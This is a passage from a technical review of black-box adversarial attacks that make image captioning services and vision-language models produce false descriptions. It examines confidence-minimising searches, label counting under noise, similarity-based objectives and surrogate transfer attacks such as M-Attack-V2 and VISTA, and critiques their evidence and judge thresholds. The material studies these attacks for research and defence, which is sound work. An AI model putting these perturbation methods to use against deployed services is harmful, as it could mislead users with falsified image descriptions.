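Customers can also discard captions. Microsoft's *Overview*, a guide to generating descriptions of images for websites, suggests accepting only captions with a confidence above 0.4 in version 3.2. Microsoft's transparency note recommends sending captions below the customer's threshold for further review. A customer with a threshold of 0.4 would have rejected any wrong caption with a confidence of 0.25. An attacker who wants a website to publish a false description needs a caption with high confidence, but this objective minimises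 confidence.

### What the objective rewards

Neither paper analyses the objective, but a few invented figures show how it differs from the margin. Suppose that a classifier with six classes returns only its top class and that class's probability. An attacker has made three altered versions of a photograph:

| Version | Right class | Best wrong class | Returned confidence | Probability margin | Outcome |
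|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | still correct |
| B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 | still correct |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.80 | wrong |

In version A, each of the five wrong classes has a probability of 0.10. An attacker who minimises the returned confidence ranks the versions A, B, C from best to worst, which puts C, the only successful one, last. Minimising the margin instead gives the order C, B, A.

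Ranking C low does little harm in an attack on a classifier, because the attacker can see that the label has changed and stop there. Ranking A above B does more harm, because it affects the search before it succeeds. The attacker would continue from A, which is far from changing the answer, instead of from B, which is close to changing it.

As long as the classifier is still right, the confidence it returns is the probability of the right class. Minimising that confidence therefore ranks images in the same order as maximising cross-entropy. It also has the weakness described earlier, because the lost probability can be spread over many classes. If the random-search comparison of cross-entropy and margin loss carries over, minimising confidence would be clearly worse than using margin loss against a classifier, but would still succeed on most images.

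With only two classes, the probability taken from the right class cannot be spread over several wrong ones. If the right class has probability p, the margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the confidence and the margin rank all correctly classified images in the same order. The returned confidence is lowest at p = 0.5, where the classes tie, and rises again as p falls further, while the margin keeps falling. A version of the image with p = 0.52 has a confidence of 0.52, but one with p = 0.40 is misclassified with a confidence of 0.60. A program that minimises only the confidence would therefore reject the misclassified version and settle as close to the tie as it could.

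### The original answer and the returned answer

The confidence in the original answer equals the confidence in the answer the model currently returns until the answer changes, after which the two differ. The two thresholds described earlier for cross-entropy apply to the confidence in the original answer. If that answer was right, a classifier with K classes is still right while the original class has a probability above 1/2, and must be wrong once that probability falls below 1/K, which is 0.1% on ImageNet.

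The returned confidence has no such thresholds. It is always at least 1/K, since the top class must have at least an equal share of the probability, and any value from 1/K to 1 can accompany a right or a wrong answer. An attacker who can't read the label therefore can't be certain from the confidence whether the answer is right.

A captioning service returns the confidence of the caption it chooses. Once the wording changes, the original caption's score is no longer returned, unless the attacker has asked for several candidates and the original is still among them. Even if the score remained visible, the thresholds wouldn't help. There are so many possible captions that 1/K is practically zero, and the 1/2 threshold assumes that the scores sum to one. The service's scores don't, since three captions in the city example scored above 0.9 at once.

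The attack on the service could therefore have gone as follows (the confidences are again invented):

| Image | Caption | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a plane flying in the sky | 0.87 |
| Scratches 1 | a plane flying in the sky | 0.71 |
| Scratches 2 | a jet flying in the sky | 0.58 |
| Scratches 3 | a group of people flying kites in the sky | 0.66 |

The search ranks the second set of scratches as the best so far, although its caption is still accurate, and ranks the third as worse. It then builds on the second set and tries to lower the score of "a jet", but that score may be a poor indicator of how close the service is to producing a caption about kites.

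How much a change like "a plane" to "a jet" distorts the search depends on how the provider computes the confidence. Suppose the confidence were the probability of the whole sentence, and the plane caption had 0.40 and the jet caption 0.10. Scratches that changed these to 0.26 and 0.24 would cut the confidence by a third, but only by shifting probability between two captions that describe the same object, which would still total 0.50. A prediction of human ratings, like the one in the 2016 system, largely avoids this problem because both captions can score highly at once.

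The attacker also needs another way to tell when to stop. Giulivi and colleagues' attack on classifiers ends when the margin drops below zero, but a caption's confidence is never negative, so someone has to read the captions and decide which are wrong enough. This is easy when "a jet" replaces "a plane", but many changes are harder to judge. If the scratched image produced the caption "a plane flying over water", a reader would have to decide whether a mistake about the background counts.

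### Whether the confidence guided the search

Both tests show that a few scratches could make a commercial service give a wrong caption. They provide much less evidence that minimising the caption's confidence was the reason.

The objective may have contributed nothing to the successful scratches in 2021, because six queries leave almost no time for it to guide the search. The same applies to the traffic signs that were misclassified just as quickly. Many evolutionary searches also begin with a batch of random candidates. Giulivi and colleagues' differential-evolution run on ImageNet had 20 candidates in each round, so a search of that type would still have been testing its first random batch at the sixth query.

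If one random set of scratches in nine changed the caption significantly, six random sets would include at least one success about half the time, so a success would not require extraordinary luck. Neither group reports what random scratches did to the captions. The random search in the ImageNet tests doesn't provide that comparison, because it used the objective too.

The 2019 search had far more time to learn, but the fall from 0.87 to 0.25 could still be due to chance, because the lowest of 2,500 numbers can be very low even without learning. Suppose that random scratches on this photograph gave confidences that followed a bell curve, with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The lowest of 2,500 independent draws would then typically be about 3.5 standard deviations below the average, or roughly 0.25. The real distribution is unknown, so we can't tell from the 0.25 alone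 whether the search did better than chance. A record of the average confidence in each round would help, because selection should make the average fall over time, while random draws would leave it level.

Even a steady fall in confidence would show only that the search could lower it. The objective also assumes that lower confidence makes wrong captions more likely. Testing that would require measuring how often captions were wrong at each level of confidence, among scratched versions of the same photograph. The 2021 results are slight evidence against the assumption, since the caption changed from "a plane" to "a jet" before it became wrong, but one case isn't enough to tell whether the assumption holds.

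The choice of photograph may also have made the attack easier. Bright curves stand out against a plain sky, and scratches on a crowded street scene might not have the same effect. The caption about people flying kites suggests that the model may have described the scratches, since coloured lines in the sky resemble kites and their strings. Describing the scratches is still a mistake about the picture, but a different one from failing to recognise the plane. Each test used only one photograph, and both photographs showed a plane, so the tests don't show how far the result extends.

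Finally, the researchers judged success by reading the captions. This is reasonable for a demonstration, since few readers would dispute that describing a plane as a group of people with kites is an error. But a success rate measured this way would depend on where the judge draws the line between a rewording, a loss of detail and an error.

### What the service returns now

The attack would still be possible today, though on fewer versions of the service. *Computer Vision retires in September* (2026), a notice from the IT company Braintree, gave 13 September 2026 as the end of support for versions 1.0 to 3.1. Versions 3.2 and 4.0 remain, and version 3.2 can still return several captions of an image, each with its own confidence.

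Version 4.0 returns only one caption for the whole image, and its reference page, Microsoft's *Computer Vision APIs (2023-10-01)*, lists no setting for extra candidates. Customers can also request captions for up to ten regions of the image, each with its own confidence. An attacker could use these captions to see which region the scratches had affected, but subtracting one region's score from another's would not give a margin, because the captions describe different parts of the image.

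Microsoft plans to shut down both remaining versions on 25 September 2028. It suggests that customers move to GPT models or to Azure Content Understanding, a service that uses generative models to extract information from images and documents. A general model does not have to return a confidence score with its description. If the customer's application passes on only the text, an attacker has no score to minimise. Asking the model to state its confidence in words is a different kind of measurement.

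### What a proper test would need

The most important addition is a control group. For each photograph, the tester would run the search with the real confidence scores, and separately send the same number of images with random scratches from the same range of shapes and colours. If confidence minimisation works, it should produce wrong captions on more photographs than the random scratches do, or after fewer queries. A third run could give the optimiser random numbers instead of the confidence scores, to show whether any advantage came from the scores or just from how the optimiser chooses candidates.

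The test would need photographs of varied scenes that the service captions accurately at the start. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one by the usual statistical standards would take about 390 photographs in each of two groups, or 78,000 queries in total at 100 per photograph. Because the service limits the rate of requests, a test this large would take a long time unless Microsoft cooperated. The tester should also fix the model version, which version 3.2 of the service allows, because the service uses the latest model by default and an update during the test could change the results.

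People who don't know which group an image came from should judge the captions. The four-point scale of Tran and colleagues would be a good starting point. They had three people rate each caption, with instructions to choose "bad" if it contained errors or missed the gist of the image. The judges should see both the original and the scratched version, so they can tell captions that misdescribe the plane from those that describe the scratches. The results should also include each wrong caption's confidence, since customers may discard captions with low confidence.

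Part of the question could be tested without a commercial service, by running ResNet-50 on the 1,000 ImageNet images that Giulivi and colleagues used and hiding every score except that of the top class. Comparing the scratch attack guided by this score with random scratches would measure how much the confidence helps, and comparing it with the attack guided by the full margin would measure how much the missing scores would add. The images already have labels, so nobody would have to judge the answers, and queries would not be rate-limited. The test would leave out difficulties specific to language, such as a caption changing from "plane" to "jet", but it would show whether the objective works under easier conditions.

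## When only the text comes back: scoring the caption by its wording or meaning

If a service returns only a sentence, the attacker has to compute the objective by comparing that sentence with the original caption or a target text. But most small changes to an image leave the caption unchanged.

Suppose an attacker fades the wings of a plane in ten small steps. The model captions the first seven images "a plane flying in the sky" and the last three "a bird flying in the sky". The gap between the logits of "plane" and "bird" may have been shrinking since the first step, and a confidence figure might have fallen from 0.87 to 0.60 along the way. An objective computed from the text stays the same for the first seven images and jumps at the eighth, so at the third image the attacker can't tell whether fading the wings further would help.

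A model's responses vary randomly, as the attack paper *MAA* (2025) also notes. This can make things worse, because a search may keep an image that scored well only by chance.

### Counting labels under noise

Attackers of classifiers face the same problem when they see only the predicted label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, rebuilt a rough score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the target label came back:

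rebuilt score = noisy copies that receive the target label / all noisy copies

Suppose the service labels two images "plane", but gives the target label, "bird", to 7 of 50 noisy copies of the first image and 21 of 50 noisy copies of the second. The second image is probably closer to the point where the label changes. The count is only approximate, since with 50 copies a true share of 42% will typically come out between 35% and 49%. If the service returns a ranked list of labels, a copy counts for more when the target is higher in the list.

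Far from that point, every copy gets the same label, so the rebuilt score is flat too. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of the target class, which already had the label they wanted. They moved it gradually towards the image they wanted to disguise, using the rebuilt score to keep the target label. They tested this on an ImageNet classifier with randomly chosen targets and compared it with attacks that used more of the classifier's output. No pixel value could change by more than 0.05.

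| What the attacker reads | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

Without the one remaining number, the attack needed 54 times as many queries. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price the paper quotes for one commercial classifier, 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise was also at most a quarter of a step on the usual 256-level scale, so a service that accepts only ordinary image files would round much of it away. Later work aims for far fewer queries. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), for example, uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where only a limited number of queries is practical.

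The attack in the middle row of the table started from an image of the target class, so it could raise the confidence of the target label instead of lowering the confidence of the correct one. Ilyas and colleagues used the same approach against Google's Cloud Vision service, whose scores don't sum to one, and made it label a picture of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%. An attacker could try the same with a captioning service's confidence score, starting from a photograph that already receives the false caption.

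### From labels to sentences

The attacker could count the captions that contain a keyword such as "bird", or average the captions' similarity to a target sentence. Counting exact matches would rarely work, because adding noise to the image can produce many different wordings. If the model draws its words at random, the attacker may not need to add noise. The attacker can send one image 50 times and count how often "bird" appears to estimate how likely the model is to use that word. This probability changes smoothly with the image.

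Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used averaged similarity to estimate a gradient. Let s(x) be the similarity between the caption of image x and the target text, and δ a random pattern that the attacker adds at a small strength σ:

estimated gradient = average over many patterns of [s(x + σδ) − s(x)] × δ / σ

The image moves towards patterns that bring the caption closer to the target and away from patterns that take it further away. If every noisy copy returns the original caption, each bracket is zero and so is the estimate. Zhao and colleagues started from an image they had already optimised on other models, rather than from the clean photograph, and found that the extra queries made targeted attacks more effective.

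The starting image seems to matter a lot. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran this method on two captioning models in *Ask, Attend, Attack* (2024), using CLIP's image encoder to prepare the starting images. These images had no effect on their own. On one model, the average similarity to the target was about 0.64, the same as for clean photographs, and adding the queries raised it only to 0.65.

### Overlapping words and similar meanings

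All these methods need a way to compare two sentences. BLEU, the measure of word overlap mentioned earlier, comes in versions that count single words, pairs and longer runs. The version for single words and pairs is:

BLEU-2 = length penalty × √(share of words that match × share of word pairs that match)

The shares are those of the new caption. The length penalty is 1 unless the new caption is shorter than the reference, in which case it is exp(1 − reference length / new length). Compared with "a plane flying in the sky", four possible captions of the same photograph score as follows:

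| New caption | Accurate? | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| a jet flying in the sky | yes | 0.71 |
| a bird flying in the sky | no | 0.71 |
| a group of people flying kites in the sky | no | 0.37 |
| an aircraft in the air | yes | 0.26 |

An untargeted attacker who minimises BLEU-2 would choose the harmless paraphrase in the last row over both false captions. "Jet" and "bird" get the same score because BLEU measures only whether words match.

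Real captions show the same problem. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives two human descriptions of one image, "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it", which have no words in common. It also pairs a caption about a girl on a tennis court with one about a giraffe on a field, and these overlap heavily because both contain "standing on top of a". Across the systems in a 2015 captioning contest, BLEU-1, which counts single words, had a correlation of 0.72 with people's ratings of correctness, so overlap carries some information about errors. But that correlation is between averages over many captions, whereas an attacker has to rank individual ones.

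The usual alternative is to compare meanings with a text encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A good encoder should place "plane" closer to "jet" than to "bird". It also gives partial credit to a caption that describes something related to the target without sharing any of its words. The objective still changes only when the caption does, but the changes are more informative about how close the caption is to the target in meaning.

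Similarity scores can miss small but important errors. CLIP's text encoder, which most of these attacks use, gives fairly high scores even to unrelated captions, as the 0.64 for clean photographs shows. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts an untargeted attack as successful once the similarity to the original output falls below 0.6. If its version of CLIP behaves like the one that Zeng and colleagues used, the new caption must be less similar to the original than two unrelated captions typically are to each other. Replacing "plane" with "bird" would make the caption false but would almost certainly not count as a success.

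A text encoder can also ignore word order. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that vision-language models may treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. An encoder with this weakness would score "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" as nearly identical.

Anderson and colleagues' SPICE measure breaks captions into objects, attributes and relations, then counts how many match. If one caption describes a girl on top of something and the other a giraffe on top of something, the shared relation earns no credit because the objects differ. SPICE is stricter than BLEU about such errors, but it accepts only listed synonyms, so it can penalise a correct paraphrase.

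### Ask, Attend, Attack

Zeng and colleagues presented their 2024 attack as the first targeted attack on captioning models to need only the model's output text. Its first stage, Ask, looks for a target caption that the model can easily be made to produce. The attacker names a topic, such as "photograph", and sends the model many randomly altered copies of the image. An evolutionary search keeps the copies whose captions best match the topic and collects the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those captions. The attacker then writes a target sentence from the collected words.

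The second stage, Attend, determines where to change the image. The attacker can't look inside the captioning model, so the attack uses a ResNet-50 classifier instead. CLIP finds the ImageNet class whose name is closest to the target sentence, and Grad-CAM, a standard method, produces a heatmap of the areas that most support that class. The heatmap has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the attack multiplies the range of each pixel's starting changes by this value. Zeng and colleagues found that different classifiers gave similar heatmaps for the same image and target.

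In the third stage, Attack, differential evolution searches for changes that minimise

fitness = 1 − cosine similarity(caption, target)

using CLIP's text encoder. The search keeps 40 candidate images. Besides using the differences between candidates, this version pulls each one towards the best so far. A new image replaces the old one if its fitness is lower or equal. Accepting ties matters when the objective is flat, because candidates can drift across a region where the caption doesn't change instead of staying where they are.

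Each candidate has 196,608 colour values, compared with 27 numbers for three scratches. The final stage took an average of 46 rounds on one model, or about 1,900 queries, not counting those in the Ask stage. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could block the attack by limiting queries.

The experiments used photographs from Flickr30k, a collection of 31,783 images, excluding those that the models described poorly. The attacks targeted ViT-GPT2, a transformer-based captioning model, and Show, Attend and Tell. The table gives average scores against the target sentence when the attack could change colour values by an average of 25, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255.

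| | ViT-GPT2: similarity | ViT-GPT2: BLEU | Show, Attend and Tell: similarity | Show, Attend and Tell: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Without Ask (random target words) | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Without Attend | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| All three stages | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The attack optimises similarity directly but not BLEU, so the rise in BLEU is better evidence that the captions moved towards the targets. With an average change of 15, BLEU reached 0.50 and 0.57. Both budgets are large. An average change of 15 is nearly twice the largest change that the CIFAR tests described earlier allowed to any pixel. The main results are averages, with no threshold for success. Zeng and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and recorded the best performance. If each figure is the best of ten attempts, an attacker would need about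 ten times as many queries to match it.

Removing Ask weakened the attack more than removing Attend, so choosing an easy target accounts for much of the attack's strength. The target "a bird is flying through air", which used words from the dictionary, produced almost exactly that caption. Targets with words from outside the dictionary failed. "A giraffe is eating grass" produced "a person is cutting a piece of food", and a target about a helicopter in the sky produced a caption about a man holding a knife. The attack can steer the model towards captions that noise already makes easy to reach, but the dictionary may not contain the words an attacker needs for a particular false statement.

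The attacker reads only text from the victim, so the attack meets the definition of text-only access. It needs two other models, ResNet-50 and CLIP, but doesn't optimise the image on either.

### AICAttack

*AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes an untargeted attack that changes a limited number of pixels. It chooses them using attention scores, the weights that some captioning networks give to each part of the image when writing each word. The attack adds up these scores over the whole caption and picks pixels from the half of the image with the highest totals. Differential evolution then adjusts the pixels' positions and colours to minimise the caption's BLEU score.

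Li and colleagues changed 500 pixels for Show, Attend and Tell and 1,000 for BLIP, by at most 50 levels per colour value. They ran five rounds of evolution on each of 500 to 1,000 photographs. The number of queries depends on how many candidates each round contains, which they leave adjustable. They don't set a threshold for success, and report the average fall in BLEU instead. On COCO, BLEU-2 started at 50.4 for Show, Attend and Tell and 48.9 for BLIP, on a scale of 0 to 100, and fell by the following amounts:

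| How the attack chose pixels | Show, Attend and Tell | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 17.9 | 7.3 |
| By attention to each word separately | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| By attention summed over the caption | 18.8 | 10.4 |

Attention added less than one point on Show, Attend and Tell and about three on BLIP. Most of the fall came without it.

These results conflict with a later test of retraining in the same paper, where the attack appears to lower BLEU-2 on Show, Attend and Tell by 31.6 points instead of 18.8. The two numbers add up to 50.4, the score before the attack, so one of the tables probably lists the remaining score as the fall. The smaller fall is more plausible, because the main comparison also lists 0.4 for an attack that changes a single pixel. If that were the remaining score, one pixel would have destroyed almost all the overlap.

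A fall of 18.8 points in BLEU-2 doesn't show how many captions became false, because the aircraft paraphrase in the earlier example lost 74 points without containing any error. Differential evolution lowered BLEU-2 by 18.8 points and PGD lowered it by 12.2, but the two results are hard to compare because PGD could change each value by only 8 levels. BLEU also has no useful gradient with respect to the pixels, because it changes only when the words do.

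AICAttack isn't strictly text-only because it also uses attention scores. Li and colleagues name Show, Attend and Tell as one network that can supply them, and it was also one of their two victim models. An attacker who reads the scores from the victim needs access to its internals. Against BLIP, the attacker could take the scores from another network and read only BLIP's captions, but would still need a reference caption to compute BLEU.

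### Text-only attacks since 2024

Ai and colleagues' attack, HardPatch, appeared in November 2026 and applies similar ideas to larger models. It divides the image into 49 rectangles and blacks out each in turn to find which one changes the meaning of the output most. This gives a map of sensitive areas from the victim's own text, so the attack needs neither a substitute classifier nor attention scores. It then fills the most sensitive rectangle with random noise and tries 200 small variations. It averages the variations that improve the CLIP similarity, moves the noise in that direction and repeats. If the attack still falls short after 100 rounds, it adds another rectangle, up to four in total.

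The choice of rectangles improved the attack considerably. In targeted attacks on captions of COCO photographs, average similarity to the target was 0.80 to 0.84 across four models, including LLaVA-1.5, but only 0.67 to 0.70 when the attack took the rectangles in random order. Blacking out the rectangles without adding optimised noise wasn't enough, as similarity on three of the models stayed between 0.46 and 0.48. Ai and colleagues don't report a test with unoptimised random noise, which would show how much the text feedback contributed.

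The standard target was the single word "Unknown", and the attack stopped once similarity passed 0.8. Averages just above 0.8 are therefore expected if the search usually reaches that threshold. They don't measure the share of images that produced the exact word. On GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, the averages were below the threshold, at 0.76 and 0.77.

The reported number of queries is hard to believe. Ai and colleagues give a typical total of 100 to 300 per image. But ranking the rectangles takes 49 queries, and each round of noise takes at least 200, so 300 would cover only one round. Using all 100 rounds on one rectangle would take about 20,000.

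HardPatch improves on the 2024 attacks in one respect, because it finds sensitive areas with queries alone. But it uses the same kind of objective as *Ask, Attend, Attack*, and Ai and colleagues don't compare the two, so it isn't clear which would do better on the same model with the same number of queries. They call HardPatch the first text-only attack on large vision-language models, which is defensible only if ViT-GPT2 and Show, Attend and Tell are too small to count as large.

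Other recent attacks do not compute the objective from a caption. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports results against GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 using images optimised on other models. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) asks the attacked model which of two inputs is closer to the attacker's goal.

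## Optimising on substitute models and transferring the image

An attacker can optimise changes to a photograph using the gradients of open models, without an objective from the commercial model under attack. The attacker then sends the commercial model only the finished image, or uses that image as the starting point for queries. The attack works if the commercial model responds to the altered image much as the open models do, which the attacker can't check in advance.

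### Matching a target picture

The surrogates are usually image encoders such as CLIP's. Like the text encoders described earlier, they tend to produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, for similar content. The attacker chooses a target picture, say of a dog, and maximises

objective = average over the surrogates of the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered photograph and the target picture

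while no pixel changes by more than the budget allows. The full-access attacks on image encoders described earlier also matched embeddings, but on the attacked model's own encoder.

This similarity measures how close two pictures are inside the surrogates. It isn't a margin, because the attacker doesn't subtract a rival's score. Suppose the photograph shows a plane. One altered version has a similarity of 0.65 to the dog picture and 0.70 to the original photograph, and another has 0.60 and 0.50. The first version scores higher on the objective, although it is still closer to the plane than to the dog. No value of the objective marks the point where the answer changes. The similarity isn't a confidence either, because it doesn't measure how sure the attacked model is of its caption.

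An attack that achieves a better objective value on the surrogates can fool other models less often. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network called SPARK to produce the alterations directly, instead of optimising each image. SPARK normally applies the same network four times. A version with four separate networks did better on a related objective, even for images outside its training set, but fooled six other models less often than the standard version (50.8% against 53.4%).

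Moving an image far from its original embedding isn't enough to make the caption match the target. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, measured that distance for three attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that it correlated only weakly with how well the caption matched the target (0.04 to 0.12).

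### Gradients at right angles

M-Attack, which several later attacks build on, matches details instead of whole pictures. At each step it takes a random crop from the altered photograph and another from the target picture, and changes the photograph to bring the crops' embeddings closer together. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (February 2026, since updated with newer models) reports that even when two successive crops share most of their pixels, their gradients on those pixels are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity close to zero. A small step that improves the match for one crop therefore does almost nothing for the other.

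Much of the problem comes from the encoders' use of vision transformers, which divide an image into a fixed grid of square patches. Shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch and misaligns the sharp spikes in the gradients. Even with the target crop held fixed, gradient similarity fell below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the two crops' combined area. ResNet-50, which has no such grid, gave consistent gradients when crops overlapped heavily. Cropping the target adds to the problem because the photograph then has to match something different at every step.

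The new attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. Each crop's gradient has a part common to all crops and a part specific to that crop, and averaging shrinks the specific parts. If one crop's gradient has variance σ², and the specific parts have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over K crops is at most

σ² / K + (K − 1) / K × ρσ²

With ten crops, the variance falls to 0.1σ² if there is no correlation, but only to 0.19σ² if ρ = 0.1. With that correlation, it stays above 0.1σ² however many crops the attacker adds.

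M-Attack-V2 also uses nearly the whole target picture instead of cropping it severely. It adds two similar photographs from COCO and carries over gradients from earlier steps. These changes raised the similarity between successive gradients to about 0.2.

The averaging takes more computation per step, which complicates comparisons by number of steps. M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack after 500, but 100 steps with ten crops require 1,000 crop gradients, twice as many as M-Attack used. In a fairer test on older models, M-Attack-V2 used two crops per step and took only 9% longer per image than M-Attack. Its success rate was 13 points higher on Claude 3.7 and 6 points higher on GPT-4o.

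### Results on commercial models

The main test used 100 pairs of source and target images, with 300 steps per image. Each colour value could change by up to 16 levels out of 255, twice the limit in the CIFAR tests of defended classifiers and four times the limit in the ImageNet ones. A later test used 1,000 pairs.

| Success rate | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
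|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

The larger test is more reliable. M-Attack-V2 succeeded less often on all five models in that test, but still led by 10 to 29 points. The smaller tests are noisy. With what appear to be the same settings, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 76% of images against GPT-6 Luna in the main test and 58% in a test of different budgets. That 18-point gap is larger than the 14-point drop on the same model from removing the averaging over crops.

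A larger budget makes attacks succeed more often but also makes the changes easier to notice. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of images against the three GPT-6 models with a limit of 8 levels, and on 13% to 20% with a limit of 4. People who knew that some images were altered picked out 42% of the altered ones at 16 levels and 27% at 8.

The choice of surrogate models also affects how well an attack transfers. In a test on older models, two encoders with 32-pixel patches gave success rates of 70% on Claude 3.7 and 79% on GPT-4o, while two with 14-pixel patches gave 6% on Claude 3.7 and 94% on GPT-4o. M-Attack-V2 therefore combines four CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. Adding two encoders from outside the CLIP family raised its success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%. Some of M-Attack-V2's lead over M-Attack may come from its choice of surrogates.

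Two studies compared M-Attack-V2 with MPCAttack, another recent embedding attack, using the same surrogates for both attacks, but they differ on how large M-Attack-V2's advantage is. The M-Attack-V2 team used MPCAttack's surrogates and found that M-Attack-V2 led by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models. Shahgir and colleagues ran both attacks with three shared encoders against six open models, on three sets of 1,000 pairs. M-Attack-V2 led by 2 and 5 points on two sets and trailed by 1 on the third, while using about 24 times as much computation. The studies tested different models and defined success differently, so the results don't contradict each other, but the large lead may not extend beyond the GPT-6 models and MPCAttack's surrogates.

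### Choosing where to attack from a model's answers

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) introduces VISTA, an attack that uses a vision-language model's text responses to decide where to concentrate the changes to a photograph. VISTA covers part of the photograph with a grey square, in 40 positions in turn, and sends three prompts for each position. One asks for a neutral description, one tests whether the model reports the target concept, and one pushes it towards that concept. VISTA also requests one description of the uncovered photograph, for a total of 121 queries.

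A region gets a high score if covering it changes the description or makes the model more likely to report the target. The change in the description has the largest weight, 40%. VISTA then matches embeddings on eight surrogates, giving high-scoring regions more of the gradient and up to the full budget. The text responses also affect the objective through the region scores, which help set how much each surrogate counts and which parts of the image it matches in detail. But the objective still measures the similarity of embeddings, not descriptions.

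VISTA-Proxy sends the 121 queries to Qwen3-VL, an open model on the attacker's machine, and never queries the victim while constructing the image. VISTA-Victim sends them to the victim, at a cost of $0.15 to $0.21 per image. Both use the 16-level budget, and each rate comes from 100 pairs.

| | Queries to the victim | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
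| VISTA-Proxy | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

Querying the victim raised the success rate by 4 percentage points on GPT-5 and Gemini and by 6 on Claude, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all three. Across the three models, VISTA-Proxy succeeded in 238 of 300 attempts and VISTA-Victim in 252. If the two versions were equally effective and the samples independent, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven. Both versions attacked the same pairs, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't report one.

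The evidence for consulting some model is stronger, at least on Claude. Without the region scores, VISTA-Victim's success fell from 70% to 19% on Claude, by 6 points on GPT-5 and by 2 on Gemini. However, VISTA's lead over M-Attack on Claude may also come from its weighting of the surrogates, which favours encoders with patches close to 32 pixels, the size that worked best on Claude 3.7. Before other adjustments, such an encoder gets about four times the weight of one with 14-pixel patches. Removing this weighting lowered success on Claude to 56%.

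### What counts as success

All these rates depend on a language model acting as judge. In VISTA's tests, the victim model describes both the altered image and the target picture, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. VISTA and M-Attack-V2 count a score of 0.3 as success, while Shahgir and colleagues and Kwak and colleagues use 0.5.

Shahgir and colleagues print their instructions to the judge, which describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "Related but not highly similar". Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. If other judges use the scale in the same way, a threshold of 0.3 admits many captions that share only a general theme with the target. Raising the threshold lowers VISTA-Victim's success rates sharply:

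| Threshold | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

There is some support for the lower threshold of 0.3. Three people who didn't know the judge's decisions assessed 300 of VISTA-Proxy's results, and their majority verdict agreed with the threshold in 93.7% of cases. They assessed whether a response matched the target's intended meaning, which is a looser test than whether it gave the same description. The threshold also rarely counts a failed attack as a success. An early embedding attack by Zhao and colleagues, which hardly works on current models, scored at most 3% on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

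Changing the judge can affect an attack's measured success rate almost as much as changing the threshold. Shahgir and colleagues had two models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra, score the same 36,000 pairs of captions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94, but GPT-6.1 Terra's were 0.116 higher on average. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, switching from Qwen3.8-27B to GPT-6.1 Terra raised the measured success rate of PRAFAttack, another embedding attack, from 72.6% to 82.4% on one set of images and from 53.6% to 68.6% on another.

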